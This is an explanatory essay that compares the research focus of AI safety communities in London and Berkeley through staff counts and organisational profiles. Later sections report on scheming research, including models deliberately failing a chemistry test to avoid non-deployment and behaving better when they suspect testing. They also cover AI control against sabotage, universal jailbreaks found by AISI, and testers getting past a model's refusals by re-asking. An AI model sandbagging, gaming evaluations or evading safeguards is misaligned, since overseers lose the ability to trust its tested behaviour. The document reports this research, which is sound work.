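# Do AI safety researchers in London and Berkeley work on different problems?

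## The claim and the two communities it compares

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. That harm might come from misuse or from systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Most people who work on AI safety live in a few cities. *There should be more AI safety hubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, D.C. People in the field often say that those in London test AI models, study their internal workings and advise governments about them, while those in Berkeley reason about what an intelligent agent is and how one might come to have the wrong goals.

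Nobody appears to have published the full claim. It circulates informally, and the closest published version is a line in that same LessWrong post, which describes "distinct identities and priorities" in the British and Bay Area movements and credits the debate between them with improving the work of both. The post doesn't name any research topics, so it supports the idea that the two places differ but not any particular account of how. There is slightly more evidence for the Berkeley half of the claim. A 2022 guide for newcomers by ES and Vaidehi, two members of the local community, called Berkeley "particularly focused on technical AI alignment", meaning the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. But that category is broad and includes a lot of the work that the claim assigns to London.

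There is also a general reason to be wary of remarks like this. The blogger worldspiritsockpuppet, in *Why opine on massive communities*, has moved in AI safety circles since about 2008 and admits to knowing only "little corners" of them now that they have grown so large. Most people who compare London with Berkeley are presumably in the same position. So the claim is a hypothesis, and really several hypotheses, any of which could hold while the others fail:

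1. London leans toward evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that bear on whether it is dangerous. An evaluator might ask whether a model could copy itself to a new computer and keep running there with no human help.
2. London leans toward interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings in order to explain or predict its behaviour. A typical question is whether the activity inside a model looks different when its answer is deceptive.
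3. London leans toward AI governance, which is research and policy work on the laws, institutions and agreements that steer AI development. Someone in governance might ask what a company should have to demonstrate before it releases a model, and to whom.
4. Berkeley leans toward agent foundations and conceptual alignment. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed agents are and when people could trust them, mostly without reference to present models; one of its questions is whether an agent able to rewrite itself would keep its goals. Conceptual alignment is wider. It covers any reasoning by argument rather than experiment about how AI systems could come to have wrong goals and what would prevent it, for instance whether rewarding good behaviour in training produces good goals or only good behaviour under observation.

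Much of this contrast is about method. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with safety mentors and has offices in both cities, describes the methods of its theory track as largely "paper, pen, and proof". It says its empirical track covers work that advances by training, probing and measuring real models. That track is the largest in the programme and includes evaluations, interpretability and a subject that the claim does not mention.

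The claim does not mention AI control, which is research on how to safely use AI systems that may be misaligned, meaning that they may have goals their makers did not intend. Suppose a company lets an AI write its software and cannot rule out that the AI is working against it. Control researchers study which checks would catch the sabotage and how much useful work the company could still get done. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, lists Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, and the UK government's AI Security Institute in London among the organisations working on this, along with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Control is therefore studied in both cities. Anyone who tests the claim by sorting people into the subjects it mentions would have nowhere to put Redwood's best-known work, which is on control.

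The subjects overlap, too. *Toward safety case inspired basic research* classes black-box evaluations, tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs, as technical governance work. If that is right, any lean toward evaluations in London is by definition a lean toward governance, so those two parts of the claim are partly the same. On the other side, MATS lists the theory of interpretability alongside agent foundations.

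A more serious difficulty is that the London list looks a lot like the whole field's list. In the interviews behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which didn't ask about London, respondents were most excited about governance research, black-box evaluations and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations the parts of a network perform. It is quite possible, then, that London just resembles AI safety in general, in which case only Berkeley would need explaining. Checking this requires comparing each city with the field as well as with the other city.

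### Who works where

The largest public body working on AI safety in London is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that evaluates the risks of the most advanced models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note on Irving's *Why I joined AISI*. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is based in London and employs safety researchers, including a mechanistic interpretability team led by Neel Nanda. Apollo Research tests models for deception and scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that developers did not intend.

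Many smaller groups share the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office and research centre that opened in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who run LISA, list Apollo, Leap Labs and the training organisation BlueDot Impact among its tenants. LISA also houses courses and fellowships for new researchers, including LASR, MATS, ARENA, PIBBSS and Pivotal, according to its strategy overview.

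Even the organisations on this short list differ in focus. Fox and colleagues argue that AISI does not make LISA redundant, because AISI concentrates on evaluating frontier models while LISA is a place for fundamental research. They also say they want LISA to house a wide range of research agendas (sets of linked questions, each set with a reason why answering them would make AI safer) so that the agendas do not all fail together. This is only an intention, and the tenants might still cluster around a few agendas, but it is some evidence that safety research in London is not all model testing.

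Berkeley has more mid-sized organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest and best fits the stereotype. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem, and it was long the main employer of agent foundations researchers. It began shifting toward communication and governance in summer 2023, according to its *Technical Governance Researcher* advert. METR is a non-profit that evaluates how much AI models can do on their own. Redwood Research works on control. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small group that looks for mathematically grounded explanations of how neural networks behave. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a group at UC Berkeley, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell works. FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022, also organises workshops and runs a co-working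 space in the city. Constellation is a shared office for safety organisations and Berkeley's closest equivalent to LISA.

At first glance, this list fits the claim badly. METR does evaluations and Redwood does control. ARC's work is mathematical, but it studies neural networks rather than agents in the abstract. Only MIRI clearly belongs under agent foundations. However, the list doesn't show how many people work at each organisation, and an organisation that specialises in something else can also do conceptual work.

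The two cities' research communities also have people and organisations in common. LISA's trustees include Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* page. MATS also lists Kidd as a co-founder of LISA. In March 2026 FAR.AI, which has its roots in Berkeley, published a report on its *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, where more than 200 researchers, policymakers and practitioners discussed interpretability, evaluation methods, governance and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves). Three of those four subjects are the supposed London specialities.

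### Where each city ends

"Berkeley" can mean the town or the whole San Francisco Bay Area. ES and Vaidehi note that people in their community usually mean San Francisco or Berkeley when they say "the Bay", and that the two are about 45 minutes apart. In 2022, they called the San Francisco community "overlapping but distinct", with a smaller share of people focused on AI, although OpenAI and Anthropic already had offices there. Both are now among the largest AI companies in the world.

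Whether "Berkeley" means the town or the whole Bay Area matters most for interpretability. Arb Research names Chris Olah of Anthropic among the people who reverse-engineer neural networks, and Anthropic's interpretability work counts as Berkeley work only if the whole Bay Area is included.

The narrow reading, which compares London with the town of Berkeley, has its own bias. London includes Google DeepMind however its boundaries are drawn, while the town of Berkeley has no frontier AI company, although neighbouring cities do. Companies that build models can run experiments on them, so London would look more experimental than Berkeley even if the non-profits in the two cities did identical work.

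"London" has the reverse problem. *There should be more AI safety hubs* counts Oxford as a separate hub and gives Cambridge an honourable mention, which is reasonable because both have their own universities and research groups. But some researchers affiliated with Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London and the University of Edinburgh work remotely from LISA's office. An Oxford researcher with a desk there could be counted in Oxford by employer or in London by place of work.

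Some employers operate on both sides of the Atlantic, so location doesn't cleanly separate the two communities. OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices. In 2024 the British government announced that AISI would open an office in San Francisco, TechRadar reported in *UK AI Safety Institute to open new US office*. Even ARC, which has a small staff in Berkeley, has told MATS applicants that it might take someone based in London.

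### Whether Berkeley is one community

Even if the boundary is settled, it may be a mistake to treat everyone inside it as a single group, and people in Berkeley have argued about whether to do so.

The argument began in an online discussion of whether the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its strategies incline it to gather influence. Someone proposed narrowing the charge to the Bay Area alignment community. A representative of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, replied that even this was too broad, because Lightcone and MIRI were very separate from Constellation and from Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving. One reason given was that the foundation behind Open Philanthropy had barred it from recommending grants to groups that build the "rationalist" community, the circle around LessWrong devoted to clear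 thinking, so Lightcone could get no money from it. The representative also cited open hostility. Open Philanthropy came out of effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with limited resources. The representative had spent much of the previous year and a half trying to reform that movement, and by then thought it would be better if it shut down.

The critic compared these differences to those between Protestant denominations, which seem large to members but tiny to everyone else. The factions go to the same events, share many motives, and tend to support the same things on important matters, including interpretability research and AI legislation. The critic suggested settling the question by looking at how fierce the infighting gets and how many policies the groups have in common.

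Neither side fully won the argument. The Lightcone representative agreed that the question had no yes-or-no answer, and conceded that a shared base of power would have been the better description a few years earlier. The office arrangements of 2022 support this. ES and Vaidehi describe two main offices in downtown Berkeley at the time. Lightcone's had room for individual alignment researchers and some rationalists, while Redwood ran Constellation mainly for organisations. Constellation's guests included staff from Open Philanthropy, ARC, MIRI and Lightcone itself. By 2025 a commenter on the guide believed Lightcone's office had closed.

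Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes the same division, though it sorts people who argue about AI by worldview rather than location. Within AI safety, it identifies one tradition that comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong and another that comes from Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, with "open wounds" between them. Justen discloses working for an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. The effective altruist tradition began among philosophers in Oxford before it spread to the Bay Area, so one of Berkeley's two traditions is partly English.

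If this picture is right, the usual image of Berkeley describes the people around MIRI and LessWrong, and the organisations around Constellation may have more in common with London than with their neighbours. The dispute is weak evidence that Constellation is closer to London, because it concerned money, influence and trust, and two groups can disagree about all of those while working on the same research problems. CHAI is harder to place because, as a university group, it draws on people with no stake in the dispute. One participant in an older discussion guessed that only about half its staff had anything to do with either movement.

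### What it would mean for them to differ

The word "leans" suggests a difference in shares. If three in ten London researchers and two in ten Berkeley researchers worked on evaluations, London would lean toward evaluations, but Berkeley could still have more people working on them if its community were large enough.

A single counterexample is enough to refute the stronger claim people sometimes hear, that a subject is absent from one of the cities. For evaluations in Berkeley, that counterexample is METR. But near-absence still matters in a way that percentages do not capture. A newcomer who wants to learn agent foundations needs at least one person nearby who can find the mistakes in a proof, and a city's percentages are almost the same whether it has three such people or none.

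The two cities might also differ in how they approach the same subject. The Center for European Policy Analysis describes METR as a specialist in testing for autonomous replication and Apollo as a specialist in deceptive and scheming behaviour. Both do evaluations, but on this description METR tests what a model can do and Apollo tests what it is inclined to do. There is a similar difference within interpretability, which a count by subject would miss. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda* profile, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind uses the internals of models for practical ends such as detecting deception and monitoring deployed systems. ARC's work aims to explain a network well enough to predict its outputs at least as accurately as one could by running it many times and sampling the results.

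## Counting researchers by city and subject

Comparing the share of researchers working on each subject in the two cities requires knowing how many people each organisation employs, what they work on and where. No public dataset covers all of this. The closest is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which assigns each technical AI safety organisation one research category and estimates its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. McAleese didn't record cities, but most of the organisations are easy to locate.

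The groups on the list that were still active in 2025 add up to 604 FTEs. An earlier edition gave a total of 620 and had two entries, of 10 and 40 people, for Apart Research, which runs hackathons for new researchers. A reader noticed, and Apart now has a single entry of 30. The other numbers are rough too. McAleese checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and the contributors to its publications, and describes the final figure as "an intuitive guess".

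### Which organisations go where

Six entries, totalling 120 FTEs, belong in London: the AI Security Institute (50), Google DeepMind (30), Apollo Research (19), the alignment company Conjecture (10), LISA with its programmes (10) and ARIA, a British government agency that funds research (1). The AI Security Institute advertises for staff in London, and Apollo's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* advert describes an in-person job there. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team was hiring in both London and San Francisco in July 2026, so some of its 30 probably live in California, but all 30 count towards the London total for now.

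Berkeley has ten entries, which add up to 125: METR (31), MATS (20), Constellation (18), FAR.AI (15), CHAI (10), Redwood Research (10), the UC Berkeley groups of Jacob Steinhardt (9) and Dawn Song (5), ARC (4) and Truthful AI (3), a small group led by Owain Evans. METR asks for in-person work in Berkeley in its *Technical Recruiter* advert, and in a later advert it expects technical staff to be in the office there three to five days a week. The Berkeley total includes all of MATS, even though MATS also has a London office.

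The table shows how these people divide by McAleese's categories.

| Category | London | Berkeley | All active groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Miscellaneous technical research | 50 | 67 | 190 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 0 | 122 |
| Safety of large language models | 0 | 3 | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 0 | 10 | 29 |
| AI control | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 0 | 0 | 8 |
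| Theoretical research | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Provably safe AI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| Total | 120 | 125 | 604 |

The count wrongly shows zero interpretability researchers in London, where DeepMind has an interpretability team. This happens because each organisation gets only one category, and DeepMind's is "miscellaneous". The count therefore can't test the interpretability part of the claim.

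The miscellaneous row is also awkward for the claim, because it holds more than half of the Berkeley list. If McAleese's description of the category is right, most of these people aren't doing conceptual alignment, which would have supported the claim but has no category of its own. He describes largely empirical work on subjects such as scalable oversight, jailbreaks and adversarial robustness (how well a model holds up against inputs designed to make it fail). And 38 of Berkeley's 67 work for MATS and Constellation, which mainly support other people's research.

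### The sum for evaluations

In London, 69 of 120 FTEs (58%) are at evaluation organisations, compared with 31 of 125 (25%) in Berkeley and 100 of 604 (17%) across all active groups.

Economists who study where industries cluster use a measure called the location quotient, and it suits this problem. It is a subject's share of a city's researchers divided by that subject's share of the whole field. A quotient of 1 means that the city has as much of the subject as the field does on average, and anything above 1 means that the city specialises in it. For evaluations:

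- London: (69 ÷ 120) ÷ (100 ÷ 604) ≈ 3.5
- Berkeley: (31 ÷ 125) ÷ (100 ÷ 604) ≈ 1.5

AI safety researchers in London lean strongly toward evaluations. Those in Berkeley also lean toward evaluations, which would surprise people who repeat the claim about London.

Berkeley's 1.5 is less reliable than London's 3.5. Only three organisations on the list are categorised as evaluations organisations (AISI, METR and Apollo), and all three are in these two cities. Everyone else who tests models, whether at Anthropic or in a university, is counted under another category, so the field's 17% is almost certainly too low and both quotients are too high. London's share is about 2.3 times Berkeley's, and this direct comparison avoids the problem because it doesn't use the field's share.

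### Control and agent foundations

Berkeley's clearest speciality among the subjects defined so far is AI control. Redwood has 10 of the 11 FTEs in that category, which gives Berkeley a quotient of 4.4. The highest possible value is 4.8, which Berkeley reaches only when it has every researcher in a subject, as it does in "theoretical research", where all four people work at ARC. The 4.4 is too high for the same reason as before. AISI and DeepMind both do control research, but none of it is counted in that category.

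If the claim is right, agent foundations should be Berkeley's strongest subject, but the count includes no Berkeley researchers in it. The category contains only three small groups, Dovetail Research (five people), CORAL (two) and Orthogonal (one), and none of them is on the Berkeley list.

A zero like this depends on very few people. The eight in agent foundations are 1.3% of the field, so if Dovetail's five moved to Berkeley, the city's quotient would rise from 0 to 2.9. The list also omits most independent researchers, who live on grants or savings, although it includes a few individuals such as Steven Byrnes. Agent foundations needs little computing power, so it may well have more independent researchers than subjects that need a lot.

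Adding MIRI back gives Berkeley 10 of the field's 18 agent foundations researchers and a quotient of 2.5. McAleese lists MIRI with 10 FTEs in agent foundations and a closing date of 2024. The date must refer to that research, since MIRI still exists and appears separately among the non-technical organisations. On this measure, the Berkeley half of the claim was therefore true until about 2024, but it depended on roughly ten people at one employer, who made up only 7% of the Berkeley list.

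### How much the result depends on the lists

It is debatable whether the staff of MATS, Constellation and LISA count as researchers. Leaving them out raises the share of researchers working on evaluation in both cities, but more in Berkeley, which loses 38 people compared with London's 10. It also avoids having to divide MATS between its two offices.

The Berkeley list might also be too short. Timaeus (8), Transluce (15), Palisade Research (6) and Simplex (2) all have ties to the Bay Area, but it is less clear that they should count as Berkeley groups. On the most generous reading, which adds all 31 people to Berkeley, the share of Berkeley researchers working on evaluations falls to 20%. Because 25 of the 31 work on interpretability, Berkeley goes from having no researchers in that subject to having a quotient of 0.8, slightly below the field as a whole.

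AISI accounts for most of London's lead in evaluations. Without it, London has 19 evaluation FTEs out of 70, or 27%, practically the same as Berkeley's share. But removing the largest evaluator from only one city isn't a fair comparison. Without METR as well, Berkeley has no evaluation FTEs, while London still has Apollo's.

| Version of the count | London | Berkeley | London's quotient | Berkeley's quotient |
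|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists as they stand | 69 of 120 (58%) | 31 of 125 (25%) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Without MATS, Constellation and LISA | 69 of 110 (63%) | 31 of 87 (36%) | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Four more groups in Berkeley | 69 of 120 (58%) | 31 of 156 (20%) | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Without AISI | 19 of 70 (27%) | 31 of 125 (25%) | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Without AISI and METR | 19 of 70 (27%) | 0 of 94 (0%) | 7.5 | 0 |

As the last two rows show, a city's "specialism" here results from the hiring decisions of one or two organisations, and a new government or a large grant could change it within a couple of years.

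Some of the disputed head counts have little effect on the shares. A member of CHAI told McAleese that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10. Using that figure lowers Berkeley's evaluation share from 25% to 23%. Counting half of DeepMind's team in San Francisco raises London's evaluation share to 66%, because the people moved are not in the evaluations category. Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising with each revision, and suggested that the current total could be too low by 50 to 100%. That would not change the shares if the missing people were spread evenly.

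The researchers missing from the list probably aren't spread evenly. The same CHAI member objected that the list counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses academics who work on safety under another name. The list has three UC Berkeley groups, with 24 FTEs between them, and no group at any London university. That makes London look smaller and more devoted to evaluations than it is. But even if nobody is missing from Berkeley, London would need about 158 missing researchers, none of them evaluators, to bring its share of evaluators down to Berkeley's. London's universities seem unlikely to have that many people working on the risks at issue here.

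### One label for a whole organisation

A worse fault is that the count classifies everyone at the AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo and METR as an evaluator. AISI's seven examples of its research areas include alignment, control and making society more resilient as AI spreads. Work in those three areas isn't mainly testing models, though each may involve some testing.

Apollo fits its label less well each year. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research says that its scheming research has shifted from evaluations, now the "second priority", to a "Science of Scheming", because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Its researchers want to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. One current project studies whether misalignment gets worse as developers train models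 on longer tasks. Apollo also has a governance team and a team that builds monitors for AI coding agents and sells products based on them. Apollo says that evaluation campaigns remain central to the research, but someone who first encountered the organisation in 2026 might reasonably have classified its work as AI control.

METR has also broadened its research beyond measuring capabilities. It now studies whether agents might take actions no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. The second question is close to control research. METR's technical staff now include Ryan Greenblatt, whom Arb Research listed in 2025 among the people working on control.

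All this weakens the evaluation figures for both cities, but it is possible to work out how wrong the labels would have to be for London to lose its higher share. Suppose that everyone at METR works on evaluations, which favours Berkeley. If everyone at Apollo does too, London keeps the higher share as long as at least 11 of AISI's 50 technical staff work on evaluations. If nobody at Apollo does, London needs 30 of the 50. At least 11 almost certainly do, since testing leading models before their release is the first item in AISI's account of its own work. It is less certain that 30 do, but London needs that many only under the absurd assumption that nobody at Apollo works on evaluations.

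### Head counts from 2026

All three evaluators have published newer figures, although they don't count the same things. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, at least double McAleese's estimate. Apollo Research said in a mid-2026 job advert that it had a team of about 35 in London and Europe, but that figure covers all roles, including recruiters and policy staff. METR's website listed 25 technical staff in November 2026, not counting its leadership, compared with 31 on the 2025 list. METR may not have shrunk, because the older estimate may have included some of the seven people its website lists under operations.

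DeepMind's safety team has no published head count, but a reader of McAleese's analysis thought it already had more than 40 people. Counting 100 people at AISI, 35 at Apollo and 40 at DeepMind, and keeping the old figures for everyone else, raises the London total to 196. Of these, 135 (69%) are at evaluation organisations. In Berkeley, 25 of 119 people (21%) are at evaluation organisations, all of them at METR.

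London's lead grows, and the one real change is that Berkeley no longer specialises in evaluations. AISI has grown so much that evaluations now make up 24% of the whole field, which lowers Berkeley's quotient from 1.5 to 0.9. London's quotient also falls, to 2.9, even though its share rose. Berkeley's 0.9 is uncertain because the calculation still uses 2025 figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and most of the other organisations. If they have grown, evaluators make up less than 24% of the field, and Berkeley may still be slightly above average.

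The AISI figure is also uncertain. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) put the institute's total staff at "roughly 100 employees", which is hard to reconcile with more than 100 technical staff plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper may have rounded the number or repeated an older one. If it was right, and two-thirds of the staff are technical, as on McAleese's lists, then AISI has about 67 technical staff and London's share in evaluations is 63%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

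The growth also makes London's result depend less on what Apollo does. On the 2026 figures, London would still lead if nobody at Apollo worked on evaluations, as long as about 42 of AISI's 100 technical staff did.

Apollo Research will soon be harder to assign to one city. In May 2026 it had three people in a new San Francisco office and wanted more than ten there by the end of the year. It now offers every open role in both London and San Francisco.

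### Policy and other non-technical staff

McAleese's second list covers 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs, who study AI policy, campaign about it or work on it in government. Seven entries, totalling 110 FTEs, belong in London: the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI (40), AISI's non-technical side (25), the Ada Lovelace Institute (15), DeepMind's governance staff (10), the campaign group ControlAI (10), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (5) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (5). A strict Berkeley list has only 14 FTEs, at MIRI's non-technical side (5), the AI Futures Project (5), AI Impacts (3) and the watchdog AI Lab Watch (1).

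The gap of 110 to 14 overstates the support for the governance part of the claim, because the non-technical list is large across the field. The two lists together contain 1,093 people, 45% of whom are non-technical. The share is 48% in London, a quotient of 1.1, and 10% in Berkeley, a quotient of 0.2. On this measure London is typical of AI safety, while Berkeley has unusually little policy work.

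London stands out on a narrower count. McAleese labels some of the non-technical organisations "governance" and others "research", "advocacy" and so on. The governance organisations in London have 95 FTEs, which is 41% of everyone on London's two lists, compared with 20% across the field. That gives London a quotient of 2.0. Berkeley has no organisations labelled "governance". These results depend heavily on the labels, though. McAleese labels MIRI "advocacy", although it has advertised for technical governance researchers, and labels the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington, "research". London's true quotient is probably between 1.1 and 2.0.

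London's figures for non-technical work depend on GovAI as much as its figures for evaluations depend on AISI. GovAI began in Oxford and now works mainly from London. Without its 40 people, London's quotient drops to 0.8 for all non-technical work and to 1.4 for the governance label. The Ada Lovelace Institute may be overcounted, because it studies many effects of AI that have nothing to do with large-scale catastrophe. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which has a similarly broad remit, guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's 25 listed people worked on the relevant kind of governance, and expected a similar overcount at Ada. McAleese agreed that some of the figures might be too high. Counting only a quarter of Ada's people would remove about 11 from London's 95, which is too few to change the overall pattern.

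Berkeley's low non-technical share is more reliable. Adding the 15 people at Open Philanthropy, whose main office was across the bay in San Francisco, would raise it to 19%, still less than half the share in the field as a whole.

### Reviews and conference papers

Two other datasets could in principle help check these results, but neither records location. Arb Research's 2025 review collects around 800 links, sorts technical safety work by research agenda, and names some researchers and funders. It leaves out policy and general tests of capabilities, so it omits most of two of London's supposed specialities. It is mainly useful here for showing that giving an organisation a single label can hide some of its work. For example, its entry on finding concepts such as deception in a model's internal activity names Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who did that work at Apollo, which the count treats as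 purely an evaluator.

The review also shows that any head count depends on what counts as safety research. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs in training. Most of them are on the teams that turn raw models into products at AI companies. McAleese's figure for technical safety researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined is 90. If the broader definition is right, and a third of those 500 people work for DeepMind in London, they alone would be enough to bring London's evaluation share down to Berkeley's. So London's lead depends on the judgement that routine product work isn't safety research. That judgement is defensible, and most people who make the claim would share it.

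The other dataset comes from a 2026 project that used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers (28%). Only 55 papers were on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, 27 on agent foundations and 9 on control.

Agent foundations accounts for 1.2% of these papers and 1.3% of the researchers on McAleese's list. The similar shares are some evidence that the subject is tiny, although its researchers often publish on forums and may rarely submit to these conferences. Evaluations account for 2.4% of papers but 17% of researchers. Evaluators write many reports for governments and companies, so this gap mostly shows that conference papers are a poor measure of their work. Conference papers are also a poor measure of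 work on control, which barely appears at these conferences.

The project recorded which organisation led each paper where it could, so someone could add cities afterwards. But two of the top three organisations, MATS with 48 papers and Google DeepMind with 42, have no single city. Most of the other papers would have no city, because in 2026 only 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available had a link to any safety organisation or funder the project tracked. A proper count by city would have to start from the authors' addresses.

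## Evaluations in both cities

Evaluators make up a larger share of safety researchers in London than in Berkeley, but the head count combines people who test models to answer at least three different questions. The same model can look safe on one of these questions and alarming on another.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it, such as whether it can break into a company's network. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it breaks in when nobody asked it to. A safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections around a model hold, such as whether a persistent user can get help with a break-in from a model trained to refuse. Each result affects how much the others matter. A model that can't hack poses no hacking risk whatever its tendencies, and good safeguards on a capable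 model don't help once someone has removed them.

So London and Berkeley could both be full of evaluators and still be doing quite different work.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests capabilities more than anything else. For example, its mid-2026 comparison *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how long open-weight AI models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through its developer. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model, but nobody can do that with a model that strangers have already downloaded. The delay is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare before attackers get today's best capabilities without the safeguards.

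AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or breaking cryptography. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight required an expert with at least ten years of experience. Models got five attempts at each task. AISI then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar success rate and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

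The other half of the comparison used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The headline gap of four to seven months comes from this result. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

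The headline fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier of hacking ability, so V4-Pro's lag on that range must be longer than seven months. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are few of them and because it can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and it is unclear whether open models will match them as quickly.

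The study included a little safeguard testing as a by-product, because V4-Pro sometimes refused a task and the testers got past this by asking again. A full attempt at a range cost about $1.19 at list prices with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Claude Opus model.

AISI tests safeguards more directly in other work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says its testers found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's protections, in every system they tried. The safeguards were improving, though, since experts needed about forty times as much effort to jailbreak the later of two models released six months apart.

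### Covert actions

Apollo Research, also in London, is better known for testing propensities. In 2025 its researchers worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. Scheming is hard to test for because a model that is covertly pursuing its own aims has reason to behave well when tested. Schoen and colleagues therefore tested for what they called covert actions, a broader category that is easier to detect. These include secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly on a test.

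One of their scenarios tests whether a model will deliberately get answers wrong on a chemistry test after coming across a document stating that the developer won't deploy models that score too well. The team built more than 180 such environments, grouped into 26 evaluations. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases. After OpenAI trained it to reason about a written set of principles against scheming before acting, the rate dropped to 0.4%.

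Schoen and colleagues did not claim near-complete success, because some of the drop from 13% to 0.4% may have come from the model getting better at recognising tests. The models often remarked in their written reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, covert actions became rarer when the models believed they were being tested and more common when they didn't.

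This is the main weakness of propensity evaluations, since a model may behave well in a scheming test only because it detects the test. Capability evaluations suffer from it less, because a model that breaks into a simulated network must be able to do so. But a model that fails a capability test on purpose, as in the chemistry scenario, will look weaker than it is. OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the problem with interpreting them remains.

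### How long a task a model can finish

METR, in Berkeley, is best known for a capability measure called the 50% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours for a two-hour task, although people often misread the horizon as the time for which a model can work alone.

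METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. The model then tries each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest form, the curve is

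P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of b. If b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its chance of success varied between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

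When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If the warning means that Mythos Preview had passed 16 hours, models took nine months to get there from GPT-5's level. At the rate Kwa and colleagues originally found, with horizons doubling about every seven months, the same progress would have taken 20 months.

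METR responded on 20 November 2026 with new measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, capabilities are still growing exponentially on tasks where software can check the answer. Models do worse on tasks that software can't check. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful, although the newest models came close. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

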